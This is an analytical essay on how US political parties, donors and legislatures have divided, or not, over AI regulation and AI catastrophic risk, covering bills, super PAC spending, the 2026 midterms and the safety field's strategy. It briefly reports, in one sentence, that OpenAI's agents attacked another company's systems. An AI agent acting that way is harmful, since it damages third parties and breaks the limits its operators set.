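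In 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS used public statements and bills to sort more than 250 members of Congress by their general attitude to AI. Mathur labeled nearly 70% of the Republicans positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats critical, and fewer than 15% of either party had the opposite label. Mathur wrote to every member to check the labels. About a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after their staff explained, often anxiously, that the member's view was more nuanced. Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its member was more positive than Mathur had thought.

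The polarization is lopsided, because Republicans in Congress are comfortable being the party of AI, while many Democrats do not want to be the party against it. This fits Wilkins's complaint in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (2026) that neither party was willing to oppose the industry, even though most of each party's voters wanted that.

*Newsweek* used votes, bills and statements to rate members from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) on several AI issues. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). On national security, which is largely about competing with China, *Media Monitor* (2026) gives 4.4 for Republicans and 3.9 for Democrats. The gap between the parties is more than three times as large on data centres as on national security.

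Neither exercise isolates AI risk. *What Washington Says About AGI*, which Zephaniah Roe posted on LessWrong in January 2026, comes closer. Roe had one AI model look up what every member had said about AI and another score the results. The search found nothing substantial for 151 members. Roe saw no partisan pattern in who took artificial general intelligence seriously, but the members who worried most about human extinction were mostly Democrats.

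Roe's list of the members who took AGI most seriously helps explain how both findings can be true. It has ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. Roe judged ten of the 11 on the Democratic side to be at least somewhat concerned about safety, but only four of the ten Republicans, including one "maybe". Most of the other six Republicans wanted above all to beat China. They agreed with the Democrats that AI would become extremely powerful but drew the opposite conclusion about how fast to build it.

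The numbers are small, and AI models did the scoring. Politicians' statements can also differ a lot from their votes, as a commenter who had started working in politics warned Roe.

By November far more members of Congress were talking about the danger. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators and 120 representatives in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Amram also graded them with help from an AI model. Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, got a B. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging him for the job, got an A, partly for saying that the most advanced models endanger all of humanity. Whoever wins, Democratic voters will have a Senate leader who has warned about AI risk, while the Republican president has sometimes called such warnings a hoax.

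### Quarrels inside the parties

Republican politicians are divided over AI regulation. One side consists of technology investors and their allies around Trump, above all David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI and pushed hard to override state laws. The other consists of populists who distrust large technology companies. Steve Bannon campaigned against the freeze on state laws, and Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, insisted on his state's right to regulate AI. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Florida, a Republican state, tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

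Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has gone furthest on AI risk itself. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing before release.

The populists also have some organized support. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes Humans First, a conservative group that protests against data centres. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a longtime figure in the Tea Party, the movement that conservative donors turned against the climate bill in 2009. On AI, some of the same activists oppose a Republican White House and the industry it favours.

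Democrats disagree mainly over how far to restrict AI. In March 2026 Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, proposed a national moratorium on building AI data centres. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called the idea "idiocy", according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). Virginia has more data centres than any other state. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, leans towards the boosters on Newsweek's scale, and was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from pro-industry groups.

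The moratorium bill mixes AI risk with other grievances. Sanders is one of the members most worried about catastrophe, and a halt to data centres would also slow the training of more powerful models. A supporter might care only about electricity bills. The bill could bring in allies who would not have joined over AI risk alone, but it also ties AI risk to the issue on which the parties in Congress are furthest apart.

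### Jobs, data centres, children and catastrophe

Whether the main line runs between the parties or across them therefore depends on the issue.

Republicans and Democrats have worked together on child safety. The Take It Down Act passed the House almost unanimously, and Hawley and Blumenthal have a bill to keep AI companions away from minors. Hardly anyone wants to defend a chatbot that harms children, and these measures burden the industry much less than a limit on its most powerful systems would.

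The parties have not settled into positions on job loss. Hawley and Warner proposed making companies report layoffs caused by AI. Wei Dai's 2020 coalition theory suggests that this may not last, because unions are a large part of the Democratic coalition. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society told NOTUS that AI can look like an attack on organized labour. Mathur, who interviewed him, found it somewhat puzzling that Democrats had not opposed AI more confidently.

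Politicians in Washington divide clearly by party over data centres, but the division is less clear outside the capital. Conservative activists fight data centres locally, and many Republican politicians have gradually distanced themselves from them. Jon Husted welcomed data centres to Ohio as lieutenant governor, but as a senator he sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the power lines that data centres need.

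Politicians are partly divided on AI risk. Democrats are more worried, and Trump's circle is more dismissive. But members of Congress who write bills on it have usually found a partner in the other party, which now almost never happens on climate.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most important of those partnerships is between Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates objected, according to Tech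 Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The two then moved the draft's section on advanced AI into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia reported on 23 July in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Obernolte sponsored it, and its five original cosponsors included Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists its main requirements: developers of the most advanced models would have to assess catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious safety incidents, with stricter duties for larger companies. The bill still aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with one national standard.

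None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committees over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans wrote to the House leaders to demand urgent action after OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). In the Senate that month, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. A single senator's objection is usually enough to do that, so it is weak evidence of what Republican senators in general think.

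The last step in the feared chain of events was for each party to block the other's bills. This stalemate looks different, because the FRONTIER Act is bipartisan, the first loud objections to its parent bill came from Democrats who wanted to protect state laws, and Republican leaders did not hold a vote. Leaders neglect bills for many reasons, but the president called the danger a hoax in September, which probably made a vote less likely.

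Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more demanding plan in November, after calling on the industry in September to slow down. The plan called for laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors.

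The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by a Republican, already includes risk assessments and outside testing. It does not include the power to block training or the compulsory wait, which would cost the companies far more. Sacks speaks for one Republican faction, so his reaction doesn't show what position the party would take on those two measures. Dai would have expected the serious fight to start over them.

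### Donors with an arm for each party

Companies that want something from Congress often give to both parties, and the AI industry planned from the start to support both. It spends mainly through a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. The group favors light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. In the second quarter of 2026 it gave each committee exactly $10 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super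 PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the industry was trying to establish a uniform message in both parties.

The main pro-safety network copied the design. Public First Action, a nonprofit, has received $40 million from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the money on condition that it not go to elections. The nonprofit is connected to three super PACs, which are a bipartisan one, one for Democrats called Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans called Defending Our Values. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money.

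Both networks therefore had an interest in keeping AI from becoming a partisan issue. Donors who need support in both parties gain little from a partisan split that turns half of Congress against them.

Other groups were less careful. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, describes two that mostly attack candidates instead of supporting them. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI workers and teachers' unions, and a former official of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. According to Gage, both groups want to make AI money a political liability and make Democrats the party that stands up to it. This is an attempt to win issue ownership, and if it succeeds, it will probably divide voters along party lines.

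On the other side, Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group, ran an advertisement in Kansas warning that Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders would regulate AI for their own benefit. An advertisement like that teaches Republican viewers that regulating AI is something their opponents want. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the group's spending in that race at $81,000, which is very little for a Senate campaign.

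### How much they spent

Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November 2026. Groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million, about 60% more than the pro-industry side's $27.9 million, even though they are seen as the underdogs.

The figures come from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI, using federal filings. In April its total was only $11.7 million, about 70% of it pro-industry. The pro-safety groups overtook the industry later. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, it covers a chosen set of committees with known ties to the AI industry, so a tracker that covers a different set will have a different total. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 seats, from White's tracker.

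Rouhandeh's count, also from federal filings, closely supports the pro-industry figure, putting it at a little over $29 million in late October. For the other side, Rouhandeh found only $21 million, less than half of Gage's number. That count seems to leave out the roughly $15 million that Public First spent supporting Alex Bores, a candidate in New York. Adding it brings the total to about $36 million, and spending in the last days of the campaign may account for some of the remaining difference.

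Totals for single races are less reliable. Published figures for the industry's spending on the Republican in South Carolina's Senate race range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

These sums exclude nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The network's three super PACs had reported $75.8 million by the summer, according to White's newsletter, Citation Needed. Some of the difference could be pledges, and some could have gone to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI.

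Think Big and American Mission received equal transfers, but by late October pro-industry groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Opposing groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Whatever the donors intended, the spending leaned in the same partisan direction as Congress.

### The midterms

On 3 November Democrats won control of both chambers, gaining more than 40 seats in the House. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) attributes part of the victory to voters' anger over data centres.

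South Carolina is the best case for that. Darline Graham, a Republican who had filled her late brother Lindsey's Senate seat in July, said in a debate that the country needed to build data centres. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", set up a website under that name and won in a strongly Republican state. But Andrews also campaigned on the cost of living, health care and ending a war, and Democrats won Senate races that night in Texas, Iowa and Kansas too.

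The party-paired networks roughly separate AI from party, because each supported candidates in both parties. The table shows the results Gage singles out.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Graham (South Carolina), Flint (Montana), Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First | Won: Rutinel (Colorado), Poindexter (Ohio), Brooks (Pennsylvania), Wiener (California) | Won: Ricketts (Nebraska). Lost: De La Cruz and Mealer (Texas), Marques (Alabama), Singer (Florida) |

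All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network supported them. In one Florida district, the industry's network backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, the safety network backed the Republican, Scott Singer, and Moskowitz won. These results give no sign that a candidate's position on AI mattered more than their party, though they cover only 13 candidates and leave out the safe seats where Leading the Future spent much of its money.

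Gage is similarly careful about the two groups that attacked candidates. All ten candidates they targeted lost (the combined count of 11 includes Husted twice), but nine were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles. The national swing against Republicans can't explain his loss, but a single district is limited evidence.

Primaries avoid the problem because the candidates belong to the same party. The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's law on AI safety, and Public First spent nearly twice as much to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry probably gained nothing on policy from his defeat.

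After that, the groups mostly avoided close contests. By Sledge's count, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The clearest results came from local ballot measures, which involve no candidates. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. People tend to put such questions on the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the results overstate national opposition. They do show that a fight over AI can unite voters who disagree about most other things.

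None of these contests was a vote on AI risk. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. But the question combined the two, and it prompted people with a subject few voters had named as a top issue earlier in the year.

The results mean that from January Democrats will decide which bills get a vote in Congress, and can bring up the FRONTIER Act or something stricter. They will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and most of the Republicans the safety network hoped to elect to Congress lost.

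## Did the quiet years prevent, delay or only postpone the division?

The low profile did not prevent today's partial division and probably did little to delay it. Before ChatGPT, few voters had any reason to think about AI, and a campaign by a few hundred worried people would probably not have given them one. But those people did use the time, and some of what they built has outlasted a change of president.

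Hardly anyone was paying attention to AI in those same years, so how lawmakers treated it then is also the closest thing to a direct test of whether low attention keeps the parties from dividing over it.

### State legislatures before ChatGPT

Congress passed little on AI before 2023, but state legislatures passed 19 AI measures between 2019 and 2022. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combined a survey of state legislators with a close study of several of these laws.

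In December 2021 the three political scientists emailed 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 offices, about 2%, took part, though they came from 44 states. Republicans made up 65% of participants, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas answered.

Most of the legislators (65%) thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) were concerned about social and ethical risks.

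Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how to regulate. Formal government regulation was favored by 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans wanted the government to monitor companies and offer incentives without formally regulating them, and 8% wanted companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's AI expertise.

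The survey was too small for "no significant difference" to show that the parties agreed. If every office answered, the comparison is between about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, and a gap has to reach roughly 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The parties could have been 10 points apart on whether to start now without the survey detecting it. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is large enough to take seriously, and slightly larger than the 19- to 24-point gaps among voters in 2026 on whether the government should do more about AI. Lawmakers thus seem to have disagreed along party lines about regulating AI almost a year before ChatGPT, when the subject got very little public attention.

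### Bail, job interviews, insurance and facial recognition

Six of the 19 measures regulated the use of AI. The others set up studies, built government expertise or encouraged the technology. Jacobson and colleagues examined five of the six, treating two from Illinois as one case.

Some courts use software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In 2019 an Idaho Republican, Representative Chaney, proposed a bill requiring proof that such software was free of bias. Another legislator denied that the bias existed, and a lawyer speaking for the state's criminal defence attorneys called it speculative compared with the real unfairness of the bail system. The bill narrowly cleared committee. Chaney then dropped the requirement and kept a simpler one, that the public could inspect how the software worked, with no exception for trade secrets. The legislature passed the bill unanimously.

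The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurance companies, was central to drafting Chaney's bill. These companies lose business when courts release people without bail, so Idaho's Republicans were hearing a business group ask for regulation.

A 2019 Illinois law, supported by both parties, required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review interview videos. Two years later, legislators considered an amendment that would require employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they relied on AI alone to decide whom to interview in person. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and one Republican defended it as a modest first step, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

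Colorado, by contrast, passed a law on a party-line vote in 2021. The law made insurers test their pricing for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes, while twelve groups working on civil rights, consumer rights or economic justice supported it.

Colorado's 2022 law was stricter. It paused purchases of facial recognition tools by police and public schools while a working group developed a policy. All six academics who testified supported the bill, and the only two opposing witnesses came from a security trade association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Some Republicans voted for the bill, including some who had loudly opposed the insurance law.

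Few voters can have been following any of these bills, yet the votes ranged from unanimous to party-line, so low public attention was not enough to keep the parties together. In Colorado, the tougher law brought the parties closer.

### What set the parties against each other

Jacobson and colleagues identify four possible triggers of partisan conflict. One is how people define the problem. Secretive software worried legislators in both parties, but talk of racial bias reminded them of a fight they were already having. Another is the policy tool. Hardly anyone objected to telling applicants about AI, but some Republicans saw reporting to the state as a burden on small businesses.

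Who takes part also matters. Republicans in the survey gave private companies much more weight than Democrats did, while both parties were willing to hear from academics on specific questions. Finally, a bill gets drawn into the existing disputes in its policy area. Business and consumer groups had long disagreed about insurance regulation. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which kept the debate from becoming another argument about crime.

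A sponsor can exploit this last trigger because new subjects such as AI do not yet belong to a settled policy area. The same bill might be about consumer protection, policing or the government's own use of technology. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for the most favorable area "subsystem shopping".

They think cooperation became harder after 2022 because AI got tied to issues on which the parties already had firm positions, developers learned to coordinate their lobbying, and legislators moved from mild rules to strict ones. Some of the early agreement may also have been superficial. Republicans could accept a notification rule because it implied that using AI in hiring was fine, while Democrats accepted it as a first step towards something tougher.

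This is plausible, but the survey and the cases end in 2022. For later years, Jacobson and colleagues rely on other people's polls and on events such as the renaming of the AI Safety Institute. None of the five laws they studied concerned catastrophe. And because they studied only bills that passed, they could not have included a bill that one party killed in committee, which would be the clearest example of what people worried about AI risk feared.

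The idea of superficial agreement is still useful for understanding AI risk. In the survey, 45% of legislators would support requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, again with no significant difference between the parties. Risk assessment is also a main requirement of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. Support for that bill may therefore be a poor guide to how the parties would vote on letting the government block training.

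### Obscurity and discretion

Before 2022, advocates kept a low profile and voters did not divide over AI risk. But AI risk was also obscure because AI could not yet do much that most people cared about, which advocates did not control, so their low profile may not explain the lack of division.

Some people did warn about AI in public. Bostrom's book sold well in 2014, and in July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI threatened civilization and that they should regulate it before it was too late. Neither party adopted the cause or organized against it. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, Americans still ranked this danger below AI's other possible problems. Lawmakers also showed little interest at first. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts one state law on AI in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024.

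If a warning from one of the country's most famous businessmen did not start a partisan fight, a campaign by a few small institutes probably would not have started one either, so their silence probably didn't prevent one. A long campaign for an expensive law might have had more effect than a speech, but nobody tried it.

If voters would have ignored AI risk until 2022 anyway, keeping a low profile did not delay the division, and the people who worked quietly made good use of time they would have had regardless.

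ChatGPT drew public attention to AI so suddenly that its release resembles an experiment. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in the spring of 2022, before the release, and another 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, so the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16.

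In the months when attention grew fastest, the parties seem to have moved closer together. Overall support clearly rose, but whether the gap narrowed is less certain. The two surveys covered different officials, and a statistical test could not rule out that support rose more among Republicans only by chance. Democrats also remained more supportive of most specific policies, including rules to make sure AI systems are safe and fair.

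Even this comparison cannot isolate the effect of keeping a low profile, because many advocates stopped doing so at about the time ChatGPT was released. By May 2023, the officials had seen both the release and a wave of public warnings about ChatGPT.

Lawmaking changed too. From 2019 to 2022, state legislators introduced roughly 150 AI bills and passed 19, or about 13%. In 2023 alone, according to Hatz and colleagues, legislators introduced 191 and passed 14, or about 7%. Each bill was less likely to pass once AI became prominent, as the theory of Secret Congress predicts, but states passed 14 laws that year, up from an average of fewer than five. These counts come from different sources that may define an AI bill differently, and some legislators surely introduced weak bills because the subject was fashionable. Still, anyone who simply wanted more AI laws had little reason to prefer the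 quiet years.

### Whether attention divides people by itself

By early 2025 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found it contradictory that effective altruists expected AI to change nearly every part of society, yet seemed to believe that the right words could keep it from becoming partisan. The critic thought they had very little influence over whether it did. *The current AI strategic landscape*, another post on the forum, calls a split between left and right almost inevitable but still looks for ways to interest right-wingers in AI safety.

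Democrats replaced Republicans as the more worried party, which growing attention alone can't explain. If attention alone divided the parties, it would have widened the existing gap, and Republicans would still be the more worried party.

In Washington, the parties have also cooperated on child safety while dividing over data centres, although both subjects have had plenty of attention.

The claim is harder to test if it allows more time for the division to appear. In 2026 a LessWrong user predicted that AI safety would become partisan by 2028 whatever effective altruists had done, because AI would matter more to voters and American politics turns any prominent issue into a fight between two parties. Few people base their vote on AI yet, so the polls so far don't contradict the prediction.

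The same user recommended delaying public attention and passing safety laws through Secret Congress in the meantime. That advice is hard to reconcile with the prediction, because a community too small to prevent a partisan split is probably also too small to control how much attention AI gets.

### The industry's choice of allies

The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued more specifically that opposition to AI would end up on the left, because the people promoting AI had already chosen the political right and the left was used to fighting big business and supporting regulation. If effective altruists refused to accept this, the critic predicted, some other left-wing movement against AI would overtake them.

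If this account is right, politicians should have divided before voters did, and the change should have begun when the industry moved towards Trump, not when ChatGPT was released. Both are roughly true. Party leaders in Washington are further apart than voters, and the parties swapped positions around when Trump returned to office with technology investors among his advisers.

But on the critic's account, Republicans should also have united behind the industry, and the fight over the freeze on state AI laws showed that they have not. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes candidates in both parties winning local votes by campaigning for limits on AI, and prominent members of Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement who oppose the unrestrained development he favours. Someone replying to the critic had expected this, because technology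 leaders had recently quarrelled with other Trump supporters over visas for skilled foreign workers, which suggested that technology leaders did not control the right.

Idaho's bail law suggests another reason why Republicans might not stay united. Businesses that AI threatens may want the government to restrain it, and long-established ones often have better connections in state legislatures than AI developers. Jacobson and colleagues expect this business support for restraint to weaken as old industries adapt or disappear and the developers get better at lobbying. It could also grow for a while if AI starts to threaten more kinds of business at once.

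If the industry's alliances caused most of the division, keeping AI risk out of public debate made little difference. AI companies had little reason to spend money on elections until AI became lucrative and lawmakers tried to restrict it.

Advocates had some control over the attempts to restrict AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and much of the industry fought it. Wei Dai had predicted that expensive demands would start this kind of conflict, but prominent Democrats were on both sides, and a Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill.

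### Ngo's case for more openness

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the field hurt its standing with the right by being too careful about what it said. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, his page of short posts on LessWrong, he says the research organization Resolution withdrew a job offer in 2026 because of his public political opinions. He had told Resolution that AI safety would be in a much better position if it had taken "a more principled truth-seeking stance a decade ago". He thought that people working on AI governance, for example, would have been less likely to side with the Democrats in a way that alienated MAGA.

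Ngo objects to taboos. He thinks that people who avoid controversial subjects misunderstand politics as a result, and that this is why the populist upheavals of the past decade surprised so many intellectuals. His objection is not really an argument for campaigning to the public, because a field can speak frankly among its own members and still stay out of the news.

He was also defending his own conduct to an employer. The politics curriculum that prompted Resolution's decision covered subjects such as racial differences in IQ. If AI safety had become known a decade ago for discussing such subjects, it might have gained some supporters on the right, but it would almost certainly have lost others elsewhere.

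If the field's ties to Democrats were the main problem, Republicans should object more to the people asking for safety measures than to the measures themselves. The Trump administration kept the testing of AI models that began under Biden, which is some evidence of this. However, anyone who wanted the federal government to act in 2023 had to work with a Democratic president, so a field with excellent Republican connections would have had the same problem.

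The AI safety field did not have excellent Republican connections. Shortly before Trump returned to office, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy wrote that the foundation had spent years looking for right-of-centre policy groups to fund and had found only a few that seemed good enough. The foundation's main donor also considered itself the wrong funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI. A critic replied that the foundation's own past choices were the reason it did not know most of the people who could do this work.

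The field's low profile does not explain its weak ties to Republicans, since that approach was meant to leave room for quiet work with both parties. If the field knew too few Republicans by 2023, it had carried out its strategy badly.

The damage also has limits. The LessWrong user who replied to Ngo and expected division by 2028 also thought that AI safety was in a reasonably good position for now, thanks to bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act.

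### What the quiet years produced

The most favourable account is that quiet work prepared people and institutions for public attention. If so, officials who suddenly needed advice in 2023 should have found it in organizations that had existed for years, and the results of that advice should have outlasted the administration that asked for it.

*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, describes the work of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety in 2015, when few other donors were interested. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would bring changes as large as the Industrial Revolution within 20 years. It supported universities and institutes, and paid to train people who wanted to work on AI safety.

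The table lists the main surviving products of these years and the federal testing office, which came later but drew on them.

| Product | Begun | Condition in late 2026 | Credit due to the low profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, institutes and training programmes | From 2015 | Active, but short of people | Some |
| AI provisions in the defence act for 2021 | January 2021 | Still law | Little |
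| Limits on selling advanced chips to China | October 2022 | Looser than at first | Little |
| Federal office for testing AI models | November 2023 | Open, but weak | Indirect |

The clearest success of the quiet years was that researchers gained experience. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute could hire Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment for years, to lead its technical safety work. A government that started looking in 2023 could not have trained someone with his experience in time.

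More publicity might have brought more people and institutions into AI safety. Berger and Oehlsen describe a severe shortage of both about ten years after the foundation began, and contrast the field with climate science, which has tens of thousands of researchers. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker credits most of the concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people who worked for years mostly out of sight. But the grantmaker also says that published writing about AI risk had influenced many of them years earlier, so the field did not recruit them entirely in private.

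The defence act is a good example of Secret Congress. At the end of 2020 Congress included AI provisions in its annual defence bill, then overrode Trump's veto of the bill, which had nothing to do with AI. The provisions required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. They also started planning for a national computing resource for AI researchers. In June 2026, according to Roll Call, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to make that resource permanent.

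People worried about AI risk deserve little credit for the act, since Congress was mostly thinking about research and competition with China. The act may still prove useful to them, because a bill to make the testing office permanent would add the office to it as a new section, according to the bill text on Bill Sponsor.

The chip controls were also meant more to slow China's military use of AI than to prevent catastrophe, though the grantmaker counts them among the achievements of quiet work. The Commerce Department announced them a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, and Trump loosened them in 2025.

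### The office that survived

The testing office began a year after ChatGPT's release, so public attention partly explains why it exists. MeriTalk notes that its mission statement changed along with its name under Trump. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the 2025 renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission, with bipartisan support. MacKenzie was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards and had good reason to welcome any continuation.

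Events in the following year mostly supported this reading. The new administration renegotiated the office's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic instead of ending them. In May 2026, the office announced that it would also test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that the office could use more resources, FedScoop reported. This is a change from the state legislators' survey, in which building up government expertise was among the issues that most divided the parties.

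Yet the office depends on the goodwill of whoever is president. Its agreements are voluntary, and no law requires it to exist. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a struggle for control in which senior officials pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access to Anthropic's models, while another White House official pushed for terms more favorable to the industry. Writing the office into law would protect it from some of this. Representative Obernolte, who sponsors a bill that would do this, told the House Science Committee that nobody could yet say how much money the office needed. He also proposed lifting the limit on how many technical experts it could hire, then withdrew the proposal.

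Later in 2026 the office changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. By November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the center's independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

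The government's work on dangerous models continues, but the public can see less and less of it. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it still had not published the framework when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

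## How the fear shaped advocacy after 2022

By the spring of 2023, it was no longer possible to keep AI risk away from the general public. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking companies to stop training more powerful AI systems for six months. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. PauseAI, a new protest group, began campaigning for an international halt.

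The fear of polarization persisted after advocates began discussing AI risk publicly. Felix De Simone, an organizing director at PauseAI US who used to work in environmental policy, regretted that climate change had become polarized and said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs." He took the climate example as a reason for a public campaign to address both parties, whereas before 2023 people had taken it as a reason to keep quiet.

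People who worry about politicization have reached different conclusions. Some want to keep technical questions out of election campaigns. Some want neutral language, more allies among conservatives, or silence on every other political subject. Others expect a mass movement to form anyway and want to help build it.

### Keeping technical questions out of the spotlight

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who writes a newsletter on AI politics, still hopes to break the chain at its first step, at least for some issues, and argues for this in *Seductive Salience*. The piece probably dates from spring 2026, since it discusses the data-centre bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez.

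Leicht expects policy to become less connected to AI as voters pay more attention to it, while many advocates expect politicians to pay more attention to what voters want done about it. Leicht predicts that once people fear losing their jobs to AI, they will blame it for any rise in unemployment, whatever the cause, and give it little credit for economic growth, because the benefits are spread thinly and the layoffs are easy to see. The dangers that worry Leicht most, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon, may give no clear warning. Many of AI's keenest critics think it is a scam, so they are not worried about how powerful it is.

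Politicians will also fit AI into whatever they were already campaigning on. Sanders fits it into his case against corporations, and Hawley into his case against large technology companies. An AI bill's success then depends on whether voters accept that connection and how strongly they feel the older grievance at the time, neither of which AI experts can control.

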